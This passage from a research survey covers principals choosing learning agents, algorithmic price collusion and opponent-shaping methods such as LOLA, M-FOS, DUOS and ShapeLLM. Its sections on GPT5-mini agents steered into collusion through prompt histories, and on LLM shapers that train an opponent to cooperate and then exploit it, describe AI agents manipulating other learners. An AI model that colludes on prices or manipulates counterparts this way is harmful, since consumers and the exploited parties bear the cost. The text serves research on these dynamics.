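- WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning.

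LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it finished near the middle.

The tournament is weaker evidence than the small table about which agents principals should send. A tournament score is an average over whoever entered, so an agent can score highly by doing well against entrants that no sensible principal would choose. LOLA also had exact gradients in the tournament.

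### Pretrained agents that keep adapting

The agents discussed so far start from roughly random policies. A firm would more likely train its agent before deployment and let it adapt afterward. Luo and colleagues therefore built a menu in which each option pairs a pretrained policy with a rule for changing it.

They sorted policies by how much each earns with the partner it trained with and how much it earns against an opponent that plays the best reply to it. A policy that does well on both can collude without being easy to exploit. In their toy prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat is robust because the best reply to it is to cooperate. They class win-stay, lose-shift as exploitable because a constant defector alternates between T and P against it. But constant defection does better than cooperating only if the average of T and P is above R. With the running payoffs, the defector would average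 25, compared with 30 from mutual cooperation, so a policy's category depends on the payoffs as well as the policy.

In the toy game's equilibrium, tit-for-tat stays fixed while win-stay, lose-shift learns. In the full experiments, exploitable policies also learn quickly, and robust ones mostly do not.

The full experiments use two firms that choose among 15 prices. Each firm earns about 0.22 per round at competitive prices and 0.34 at the prices a monopolist would set. The collusion index measures how far the average profit has moved from the first figure to the second, as a percentage. For Q-learning, 500 training runs produced 1,000 policies, from which the researchers took three groups:

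| Group | Payoff with its training partner | Payoff against its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Less collusive | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Exploitable | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robust | Top third | Top third |

The menu has ten agents, made up of one for each group at each of three learning rates and a fast learner that starts at random. The researchers drew policies from each group 40 times and ran every pairing from 100 starting points. They redrew whenever two policies had trained together, since such a pair might collude only because of that shared training.

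The next table gives the equilibria in which principals randomise between agents. When several existed, Luo and colleagues reported the one that spreads its probability most widely. "Fast", "medium" and "slow" mean alpha values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005.

| Setting | Agents sent in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | Exploitable fast 49%, robust medium 28%, robust slow 13%, robust fast 10% |
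| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | Robust slow 83%, less collusive fast 17% |
| Both costs 0.8, 10,000 rounds | Robust slow 53%, less collusive slow 23%, exploitable fast 17%, exploitable slow 8% |
| Costs 1 and 0.8, 10,000 rounds: the high-cost firm | Robust slow 76%, exploitable slow 24% |
| The low-cost firm in the same game | Less collusive slow 91%, less collusive fast 9% |

The first setting also has an equilibrium in which both firms always send the exploitable policy with fast learning. Its collusion index reaches about 70%, but the agents take time to get to that level. The firms' average profit over all 10,000 rounds is therefore only about 0.28, which corresponds to an index of roughly 50%. This lower figure better measures what the principals gain, since every round counts for them.

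Fast learning helps an agent with an exploitable policy because the agent can stop cooperating with an opponent that takes advantage of it. An agent with a robust policy risks losing more by changing it. The randomly initialised agent reached about 65% collusion with copies of itself, but most of the pretrained agents exploited it, so it is not part of the equilibrium.

A shorter horizon favours agents that start with a good policy. If firms update their prices every 15 minutes, 3,000 rounds take about a month and 10,000 take over three. At 3,000 rounds, the equilibrium mix consists mainly of slow, robust agents, and its average profit implies a collusion index of about a fifth, compared with about a third at 10,000 rounds. Robust policies can collude, but two that have not played each other before often fail to coordinate on how to do so.

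Collusion also fell when both firms had lower costs, although there was more profit to share. Lower costs make undercutting more attractive, so principals shifted towards agents that protect themselves.

Unequal costs had a stronger effect. The low-cost firm did best with an agent that priced competitively and hardly changed, and collusion did not last. An earlier, well-known experiment had found an index of about 76% even with one firm's costs twice the other's, but its agents had identical settings on both sides. If the principals may choose, the low-cost firm has no reason to accept those settings. (Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows the other's costs, which real competitors may not.)

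### Other algorithms on the menu

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule chooses the action with the highest estimated payoff after adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. Luo and colleagues had principals choose from a separate set of 13 UCB agents. In the mixed equilibrium, the principals choose exploitable and robust policies equally often, both with a learning setting of 0.5. They also collude more than principals with Q-learning agents do.

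For language models, a record of earlier play in the prompt takes the place of the pretrained policy, and a strategic hint takes the place of the learning rate. The researchers considered two OpenAI models, GPT5-nano and GPT5-mini. GPT5-nano nearly always went straight to the competitive price, so they continued with six versions of GPT5-mini, which played 50 rounds with four possible prices.

For two of the six versions, it was an equilibrium for both principals to send that version. One had a history of playing tit-for-tat and a hint to predict the opponent's strategy and best-respond to it. The other had a history of playing a robust Q-learning policy and no hint. Both earned close to the monopoly profit, whether they played a copy of themselves or each other. Against the equilibrium mix of these two, any of the other four versions would have earned a principal about 0.05 less per round,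 nearly half the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

The version with neither a history nor a hint priced competitively unless play started at high prices. Most versions behaved like grim trigger, so once cooperation broke down it tended not to recover. But with some partners, the version that had played tit-for-tat kept trying high prices after a long stretch of competition until the partner followed. These are small samples of a few prompts, but they suggest that a principal can make a language model collude just by choosing which past games to show it.

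### Learning rules that spread by success

Principals might copy whatever learning rules have worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Rules would then spread through the population according to their payoffs.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied this process with two learning rules and memory-one policies. A selfish learner tries small random changes to its policy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. The alternative, which may be called a team learner, tries the same kind of changes but usually keeps those that raise the two agents' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and those that reduce the difference when their payoffs are far apart.

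In a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, compared with most pairs that included a team learner. When a team learner and a selfish agent both start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. It cannot cooperate unconditionally for long, because the payoffs would become unequal. Once its policy rewards cooperation enough, the selfish agent gains by cooperating too.

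The researchers put the average payoffs after n learning steps in a two-by-two table, which amounts to final-game scoring with n updates. They then let the rules compete under the replicator equation:

growth of the team learners' share = share × (1 − share) × (team learners' average payoff − selfish learners' average payoff)

| Learning steps before scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learners take over from any mixture |
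| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough takes over |
| More than about 60 | Team learners take over from any mixture |

Selfish learners die out after long training, even though a selfish learner always earns at least as much as a team learner when the two are paired. The relevant comparison is between agents facing the same opponent, and a team learner earns more against a selfish learner than another selfish learner would. If scores were summed over training, team learning would presumably take longer to gain the advantage, because the early steps, when selfish learning earns more, would also count.

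Both parts of the team rule are necessary. An agent that optimized only the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and one that optimized only equality often ended up with equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning could survive in some other games, mainly those where selfish pairs already reach a high total payoff.

Evolution can also favour the more selfish learner. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let agents differ in how sensitive they are to payoffs. At each step, one agent compares its payoff with what its other move would have earned, and switches with probability

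1 / (1 + e^(−sensitivity × gain))

An agent with zero sensitivity picks each move with equal probability, and a very sensitive one nearly always picks the better move. Their main model uses a single-round game, so policies cannot react to each other.

The running payoffs make this easy to work out. If gains are measured in units of R − P, or 20 points, defecting always gains half a unit, so each agent cooperates with probability 1 / (1 + e^(0.5 × sensitivity)). That is 27% at a sensitivity of 2 and 8% at a sensitivity of 5. The average payoffs of the agent on the left are then:

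| | Other's sensitivity = 2 | Other's sensitivity = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity = 2** | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| **Sensitivity = 5** | 17.3 | 11.5 |

The choice of learning rule is another prisoner's dilemma, because the more sensitive learner always does better, but two sensitive learners do worse than two noisy ones. In most prisoner's dilemmas that Couto and colleagues examined, sensitivity kept rising over the generations while average payoffs fell.

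The exceptions occurred when T − R was small compared with P − S. In those games, an agent that sometimes cooperates by mistake makes the other more likely to cooperate, so some noise is useful. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues found that a slow learner can beat a fast one in the same kind of game. When Couto and colleagues replaced their learning rule with four others, the evolutionary paths could be quite different, but noise survived in some games under each rule.

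The two evolutionary studies fit together if one looks at what the agents can do. McAvoy and colleagues' agents can reward cooperation in later rounds, and long training then favours a rule that finds such policies. Couto and colleagues' agents can only become better or worse at choosing the dominant move. (In a small extension that let agents choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, the result depended on how much they discounted the future.)

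The outcome also depends on how agents are matched. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 naive gradient learners with memory-one policies. They mostly learned to defect in fixed pairs, but the whole population eventually learned to cooperate when each agent got a new random partner before every update. Wolfe and Plotkin's uniform populations did not learn to cooperate, but their agents had simpler policies and played everyone before each update. A table based on fixed pairs can therefore make naive learning look worse than it would be in a market where partners change. However, a population in which everyone uses the same rule doesn't show whether one principal would gain by switching to another.

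### Changing the menu

Adding an agent to a menu doesn't change the existing payoffs, but it may give a principal a better reply and so break an equilibrium. Removing an agent can break only the equilibria in which a principal chooses it.

Whichever two or three of the four eta values in Hutter's table are available, there is still an equilibrium in which both principals earn about 29 or more, if the averages are taken at face value. The advice to choose 3 depends on which other values are available, but principals end up with cooperating agents either way, at least when they choose among LOLA agents with moderate values of eta.

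Luo and colleagues tested their results by adding agents. When they offered only exploitable and robust policies, with five learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the equilibrium no longer included the exploitable ones. Principals instead mixed between two robust agents, with a collusion index of about 40%. Switching to an exploitable agent would have lowered a principal's payoff only slightly, so collusion seems more stable than the particular choice of agents that produces it.

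A second test changed the agents' initial expectations. The main experiments rescaled the Q-learners' estimates so that they started out expecting collusive profits. When principals could also choose agents with lower expectations, they sent only robust agents with those lower expectations, and collusion declined. The exploitable fast learner that had supported the 70% equilibrium still had the highest average score against the whole menu, so it would have won a tournament. But a principal who sent it against the equilibrium mix would have lost about 9% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

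Adding one Q-learner with a random starting policy to the UCB menu produced the most striking change. Pretrained Q-learners had exploited this agent, but it was a good reply to most UCB agents and became part of the equilibrium. The high level of collusion among UCB agents therefore depends partly on excluding other algorithms from the menu.

Researchers can search for the agent that does the most damage instead of guessing which agents to add. Lee and colleagues, whose DUOS later won a tournament of opponent-shaping methods, used this idea in training. They repeatedly trained an opponent to exploit the current rule, added it to the pool and trained the rule again. The proposed equilibrium fails if the search finds a profitable opponent, but if it finds none, the rule may be robust or the search may have been too weak.

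## Shaping an opponent's learning over a whole training run

A naive learner's final behavior depends on the opponent it trained against. A principal may therefore benefit from sending an agent that accepts lower payoffs early in training, if this makes the opponent more cooperative later.

Suppose a naive learner plays a series of long repeated games with the running payoffs. Between games it adjusts only y, the share of rounds in which it cooperates. The learner starts with y at 0.5 and has an alpha of 0.01. Against an unconditional defector its slope is −10, so y falls by 0.1 after each game until it reaches 0. The defector earns 25, 22, 19, 16 and 13 in the first five games, and 10 in every later game.

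Another agent could cooperate 60% of the time after the learner cooperates and never after the learner defects. The learner's slope is then 30 × 0.6 − 10 = 8, so y rises by 0.08 after each game. This agent earns 10 + 24y, which is 22 in the first game and 34 from the eighth game on. Its total trails the defector's for the first two games and leads from the third, and the early shortfall doesn't count under final-game scoring.

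### Extortion

The second agent in this example is an extortioner. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. Policies with this power are called zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that equals zero in the proof.

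The example needs no determinants. Count each payoff from the 10 earned by mutual defection, and call the excess the surplus. In the long run the extortioner cooperates 0.6 times as often as the learner, so the surpluses are

extortioner: 30y − 10 × 0.6y = 24y

learner: 30 × 0.6y − 10y = 8y

The extortioner's surplus is three times the learner's for every y. It makes no difference when the learner cooperates or how much of the game it remembers. To get m times the learner's surplus, the extortioner has to cooperate after a cooperation with probability

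r = (3 + m) / (3m + 1)

The payoffs below are for a learner that has learned to cooperate in every round.

| m | r | Extortioner's payoff | Learner's payoff | Learner's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 34 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 35.8 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Without limit | 0.33 | 36.7 | 10 | 0 |

A greedier agent therefore waits longer for cooperation, because a learner that gains less from cooperating learns to cooperate more slowly. When r is exactly one third, the learner has no incentive to change its behaviour. Its payoff is then 10 + 30q, where q is again the probability of cooperating after a defection, so the other agent can fix the learner's payoff by choosing q. Press and Dyson described this power too.

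A naive learner gives in to the extortioner because full cooperation earns it 18 and refusal earns it only 10. The extortioner's payoff of 34 under full cooperation does not enter the learner's gradient. By refusing, the learner would lose 8 points and the extortioner 24, so the learner has a credible way to bargain. A naive learner does not bargain, though, because it treats the extortioner's policy as fixed.

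Extortion works less well against other kinds of opponent. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero. If each cooperates 0.6 times as often as the other, neither cooperates at all. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) adds that some learning rules generally don't lead a player to cooperate fully with an extortioner, and that two players who understand each other's reasoning may both refuse, as in an ultimatum game.

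People can also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and over half of the extortioners ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

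### Training as one long decision problem

LOLA accounts for the other agent's next update, but a shaper may need many updates to turn a defector into a cooperator. To look further ahead, LOLA has to differentiate through a longer chain of updates, which soon becomes impractical.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed this limit by treating the opponent's whole training run as a single decision problem. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

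1. Both agents start with random memory-one policies and play a repeated game.
2. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. M-FOS reads the five probabilities that each agent used in the last game and outputs the five that it will use in the next one.
4. After 100 games, M-FOS adds up its payoffs, giving slightly less weight to later games. Both agents then start again from new random policies.

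Over many such runs, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network that picks the policies to increase the total payoff. It treats the opponent's learning rule as part of the environment, so M-FOS needs neither the rule's derivatives nor a description of it. M-FOS can learn to accept lower payoffs in the tenth game to get higher ones in the fiftieth.

But this approach needs an opponent that it can train against repeatedly. Lee and colleagues used about four million training runs to reproduce M-FOS. No competitor would start from scratch that often, so a principal needs a good simulation of the agents it expects to meet.

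Later methods keep the idea but change what the shaper observes and controls.

| Method | What it observes | What it chooses | What its training maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Both policies from the last game | Its policy for the next game | Discounted total over the opponent's training run |
| Good Shepherd | The last round | One policy for the entire run | Total over the run |
| SHAPER | Its own record of play, kept from game to game | Its next move | Total over the run |
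| COALA-PG | Its own record of play, kept from game to game | Its next move | Total over the run, averaged over parallel games |

(In the Coin Game, where policies are too large to read directly, M-FOS observes past play instead.)

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) is the simplest of these, because the agent the principal finally sends doesn't learn. The researchers gave this agent a memory-one policy and matched it with a naive learner that took 50 gradient steps. They added up the payoffs over those steps, adjusted the policy to raise the total, and repeated this 10,000 times with a new random learner each time. One version differentiates through the learner's updates. Another tries slightly altered policies and moves towards the ones that earned more, so it needs no access to the learner's workings.

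McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) report in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* that constant defection is the best reply to most fixed policies, so the choice of policy matters. In their simulations, a selfish learner quickly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. It also learned to cooperate with win-stay, lose-shift, but sometimes slowly and while temporarily reducing the other player's payoff.

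Balaguer and colleagues compared their agent with several such policies and with LOLA in twelve two-player games. Their agent clearly beat them all in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other eleven games it only matched the best alternative, so training a shaper may not be worth the effort in those games.

SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), merges M-FOS's two levels into one recurrent network. The network keeps its memory from one game to the next, so it can detect that the opponent is changing.

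COALA-PG also uses a single network with a long memory, but it trains it with gradients. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, designed it for opponents that learn from a batch of B parallel games at a time. A single move affects the rest of its own game at once. It also slightly changes the opponent's next update, and that update affects all B games from then on. COALA-PG therefore gives each move a credit of

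(payoff from the rest of this game) / B + (payoff from all later games, averaged over the batch)

and adds up the resulting gradients over the batch instead of averaging them. Meulemans and colleagues argue that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. With the same network and a naive opponent, their M-FOS agent defected from the start. The COALA-PG agent first induced the learner to cooperate and exploited it towards the end of the run, which earned more.

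### Taking more than extortion allows

A shaper that changes its policy during training can take more from a naive learner than the extortioner in the opening example does. Once that learner cooperates in every round, the shaper can defect for one game, earning 40 while the learner earns 0. The learner then lowers y to 0.9. In the next game the shaper cooperates after two thirds of the learner's cooperations, so the shaper earns 31 and the learner earns 19. The learner's slope is now 10, so the learner raises y back to 1, and the shaper can defect again.

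Over this cycle the shaper averages 35.5 and the learner 9.5. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees it at least 10. If the shaper used a fixed policy, it couldn't keep the learner below 10 for long, because the learner would eventually find a better reply. The cycle works because the learner is always responding to the shaper's previous policy.

M-FOS learned a similar trick by itself. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, it averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, worse than the −2 of mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between defecting and something like extortion. Lu and colleagues also trained it against an opponent that could see its next policy and play an almost perfect reply, which left no delay to exploit. M-FOS then learned a policy close to a zero-determinant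 extortion strategy and averaged −0.71.

The next table gives the payoffs of the agent on the left.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

In the earlier menu of naive learners, LOLA and second-order LOLA, it was an equilibrium for both principals to choose LOLA. That is no longer true when M-FOS is available, because M-FOS is the best reply to every algorithm in this table. Two principals who both choose M-FOS come close to full cooperation.

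But the bottom row overstates what a principal can gain from using M-FOS. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each pairing, so one agent exploits naive learners and a different one cooperates with another M-FOS agent. A principal who doesn't know which agent the rival will send would have to pick one of them. The result against LOLA also depends on the training algorithm. Lu and colleagues tried two and reported the better one. With the other, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02.

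### DUOS

Lee and colleagues' DUOS (November 2026) is a single rule meant for many opponents. After each match of 20 rounds, a small network takes as input how often each situation came up, how often the opponent cooperated in it, and what DUOS was doing and earning there. For each situation, it outputs how much to raise or lower DUOS's chance of cooperating. The network keeps a memory of earlier matches, but its weights are fixed after training.

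Training maximised an equally weighted average of the mean payoffs over roughly the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 matches. This several-horizons scoring rule rewards agents that shape their opponent's learning quickly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both begin by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the last of 50 matches, the learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS averages 3.96 per round over the whole run and the learner averages 0.90, again less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

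To test whether DUOS had only found a good fixed strategy, Lee and colleagues played its final policy unchanged from the first match. By the end, the same learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's average payoff over the run fell to 1.42. So the final policy exploits a cooperative learner, but it took the policies DUOS played earlier to make the learner cooperative.

Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperate with each other in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches and in 99.8% of the final rounds. Copies from different training runs also cooperate, so cooperation doesn't require identical copies.

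This is weaker evidence for cooperation between selfish shapers than it looks. DUOS spent 40% of its early training playing against itself, and in those matches Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of the two copies' payoffs. That makes sense for a designer who expects many customers to use the same agent, but it removes the conflict of interest from that part of training. A later variant trained only through self-play with this shared reward reached full cooperation within about ten matches.

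Lee and colleagues also held a tournament. These are the average payoffs of the agent on the left against some of the other entrants in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Naive | LOLA | SHAPER | M-FOS | DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | – | 2.60 | 1.57 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| **LOLA** | 2.90 | – | 1.77 | 1.53 | 2.76 |
| **SHAPER** | 3.53 | 1.92 | – | 1.35 | 2.13 |
| **M-FOS** | 3.88 | 1.66 | 1.42 | – | 2.00 |
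| **DUOS** | 3.96 | 2.58 | 1.93 | 1.73 | 2.93 |

The LOLA agent here estimates its opponent's policy from observed moves. DUOS had the highest average among nine entrants, 2.18, followed by LOLA with 1.96. DUOS would still lead without the matches against the naive learner, and it was first after only ten matches. It earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, mostly by small margins, but this matters little because a principal cares about its own payoff, not about beating the rival.

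The last column matters more to two principals who are each choosing an agent. None of the other eight entrants earned as much against DUOS as another DUOS did, so both principals sending DUOS is an equilibrium if they can choose only among these nine. This is less certain if they can send other agents, because an opponent trained specifically to exploit DUOS, with access to its current policy, earned about 0.08 more against it than tit-for-tat did.

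Across five games DUOS came first in the average of normalised scores, with 0.815 to SHAPER's 0.713 and M-FOS's 0.614, but only four entrants played all five. Its results in the individual games were less even:

| Game | DUOS's rank | Number of entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 9 |
| Matching pennies | 2 | 7 |
| Chicken | 3 | 7 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 7 |
| Coin Game | 3 | 5 |

In the stag hunt, two players earn the most by both hunting the stag, but hunting hare is safer. DUOS reused the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma for this game and for chicken. In the Coin Game, it didn't really learn to shape its opponent's learning. Its rule could only rescale an ordinary learning step, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged.

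The comparison with other methods has gaps too. Lee and colleagues left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they couldn't reproduce those methods' published results, and their version of SHAPER fell slightly short of its target in the prisoner's dilemma. But M-FOS and the naive learner had an advantage in the comparison, access to the opponent's policy, which DUOS lacked.

### When two shapers meet

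In the tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER earned only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, not much more than mutual defection. Both had trained only against naive learners, so each seems to have demanded concessions that the other never learned to make. (In chicken, they mostly crashed.)

The extortion example explains what is at stake. Suppose each of two agents can either hold out, by playing the extortion strategy with an m of 3, or give in and always cooperate. The payoffs to the agent on the left are

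| | The other holds out | The other gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds out** | 10 | 34 |
| **Gives in** | 18 | 30 |

Holding out is the better choice only if the other agent gives in. A shaper can therefore exploit an opponent only if the opponent adjusts to the shaper and the shaper doesn't adjust in return. If neither adjusts, both get 10.

If both adjust, they can end up cooperating. Each faces an opponent with an r of 0.6, so each gains by cooperating more. They can do this without becoming unconditional cooperators, who would be easy to exploit. If both always answer cooperation with cooperation and forgive 40% of defections, r is still 0.6 and they cooperate in every round.

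Meulemans and colleagues found this sequence in their experiments. Agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, their policies became cooperative. This probably also explains why M-FOS cooperates with itself in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where training starts with only naive opponents and gradually replaces them with other M-FOS agents.

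Mixing the opponents from the beginning also works. In a group of naive learners and shapers, training against the naive learners moves a shaper from defection towards extortion, and training against other shapers moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. Shapers update only at the end of a long run, so they never see each other learn within a run and don't learn that a reciprocal policy can make an opponent more cooperative.

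LOLA gets both influences from a single update. Its imagined opponent takes a naive learning step, which rewards shaping, but starts from the real opponent's current policy, which may be extortionate. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look many steps ahead, the imagined opponent drifted too far from the real one, and two LOLA agents ended up with low payoffs. The agents had been trying to extort each other, not simply defecting, since a new naive learner trained against one of their final policies gave in to extortion. Hutter's LOLA agents also cooperated less often at very high values of eta, perhaps for a related reason.

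The evidence is strongest in the simple version of the game, where the agents can compute exact gradients. Meulemans and colleagues also reported cooperation between COALA-PG agents with long memories, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where two players share the work of cleaning a river. But Lee and colleagues, who had to rebuild the method because its code wasn't public, reproduced only its success against naive learners. In their version, training in a mixed group produced hardly any of the reported cooperation.

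### Agents that work out whom they are facing

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (February 2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result without naive learners or special shaping methods. Their agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the entire game so far. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy with random probabilities, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

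To do well against so many different policies, an agent has to work out during the game how its opponent plays and then adapt. This is in-context learning, which changes the agent's behaviour but not its parameters. It also makes the agent open to extortion, just like a naive learner. When the researchers froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two such extortioners then trained together, each drew the other towards cooperation, first within games and then in what they learned between games.

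The agents in the full experiment therefore adapt both quickly within a game, which lets others shape them, and slowly across games, which teaches them to shape others. They learned to cooperate under each of two training algorithms, one of them a standard method that maximises only each agent's own payoff.

Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed either the variety of opponents or the uncertainty about them. Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection, as did agents that were given a label identifying learning opponents and the exact policy of fixed ones. An agent with that information no longer has to learn from its opponent's moves, so the opponent has less to influence.

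Transparency helps Hutter's agents cooperate, which seems to conflict with this result, but those agents could predict how the other would respond to them. A label reveals only what kind of opponent an agent faces. Information about an opponent helps cooperation if it lets each agent's behaviour depend on the other's, and can harm cooperation if it replaces that dependence.

### What decides between exploitation and cooperation

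Aiming for a high total payoff over the opponent's training can produce either result. Which one occurs depends largely on the opponents the shaper faced before the principal deployed it.

| How the agents trained | What they do with each other |
|---|---|
| M-FOS, against naive learners only | Almost the lowest payoffs between copies in Lee and colleagues' test |
| M-FOS, against naive learners, then gradually against each other | Cooperate |
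| Shapers in a group with naive learners | Cooperate |
| Shapers in a group without naive learners | Defect |
| DUOS variant, against copies only, for their average payoff | Cooperate |
| Sequence models, against each other and varied fixed policies | Cooperate |
| The same sequence models, told whom they face | Defect |

(The second and third rows describe the prisoner's dilemma with agents that can use exact payoffs.)

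Naive learners in the training mix thus help shapers cooperate later, even though the shapers exploit them. The naive learners may be unnecessary if one designer trains a common rule for both sides, as the DUOS variant shows. Two firms that buy their agents from the same supplier might achieve cooperation this way. Rivals that develop their agents separately would each have to rely on how the other trained its agent.

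A single principal does best with an agent that exploits naive learners and cooperates with other shapers. Among the agents here, DUOS comes closest. Sending an agent trained only to exploit is risky because the rival may not be naive. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS earned 3.88 against a naive learner, but only between 1.05 and 2.61 against its other opponents. Sending a naive learner is riskier still, as it earned 0.90 against DUOS and 1.08 against M-FOS.

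A shaper can exploit a slow learner's delayed reactions, but it has to wait longer for the learner to become cooperative. If training may stop soon, a principal might be better off with a strategy like tit-for-tat, which gives the learner the steepest slope towards cooperation and earns 30 at the end, only four points less than the extortioner.

### Shaping between language models

Language models can shape each other as well. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, on repeated games of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner's input covered only the last round, and it updated after every set of games. The shaper's input also included a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both had cooperated, and it updated only after its opponent had updated five times. The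 researchers call this method ShapeLLM.

Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 per round after training and its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced its cooperation to almost none.

Surprisingly, the opponent still cooperated at that point, even though defecting would have earned it a higher reward. A likely reason is that it had almost stopped trying defection, and an agent that learns from sampled moves can't find out that defecting earns more if it hardly ever defects.

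The result held for opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper earned at least 3.95 in each case. The less the opponent cooperated at first, the longer the shaper had to cooperate before it could exploit the opponent. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current game was not enough to produce the effect.

A shaper can also lead its opponent to cooperate if mutual cooperation is the shaper's own best outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation enough to make this so, and the opponent learned to cooperate and earned 2.86, even though its own payoffs were still those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, the rewards didn't need to be changed because both players already prefer the cooperative outcome. A shaper led every pair to hunt the stag, whereas 90% of ordinary pairs had settled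 for hare.

These experiments used one small model that answered with a single token, so the agents couldn't threaten, promise or explain. Two ShapeLLM agents never played against each other. Weis and colleagues suggest that large models are good candidates for cooperation because they adapt in context and were trained on very varied behaviour, but the researchers tested this only with small networks built for the prisoner's dilemma.

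## Giving one's own agent a false objective

A principal can influence the other agent's learning by sending an ordinary agent and giving it payoffs that differ from the principal's own. This takes less computation than training a shaper, which requires many simulated runs against the opponents it may meet. The misinformed agent chooses moves that would be bad for its principal if the other agent never changed. But the other agent adapts, and the principal may gain more from that adaptation than it loses from the moves themselves.

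### Owners and managers

Economists studied this idea before learning agents were common, with managers as the agents. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled two competing firms whose owners each write a contract for a manager. The managers know both contracts and then choose how much to produce. Each manager tries to maximise

w × profit + (1 − w) × sales revenue

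Profit is revenue minus costs, so this is the same as revenue minus w times costs. With a w of 0.8, a manager behaves as if the firm's costs were 20% lower and produces more. The rival manager responds by producing less, because the extra supply lowers the price. The owner becomes a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first and lets the other respond. But the other owner can do the same, and if both set w below 1, the firms produce so much that both owners earn less than if they had rewarded profit alone.

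If the firms sell different products and compete on price, the distortion is reversed. Each owner sets w above 1, so the manager behaves as if costs were higher and charges more. The rival manager then raises prices too, and both owners benefit.

This works only if the rival manager reacts to the contract. Fershtman and Judd assumed that managers know each other's contracts, but expected repeated play to reveal the incentives anyway. They also noted that an owner who orders a fixed output leaves the rival nothing to influence. They gave the manager discretion because owners write contracts before they know demand or costs. A principal who chooses between a fixed program and a learning agent faces much the same trade-off.

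Delegation can achieve much more with richer contracts. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that if the contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto-optimal outcome, such as mutual cooperation in the running example, can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. This result doesn't carry over directly to learning agents, because their users usually can't see what rivals told their own agents.

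### Misreporting to a learning agent

In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, the agents play T rounds to maximise the payoffs their users reported, though the users receive their true ones.

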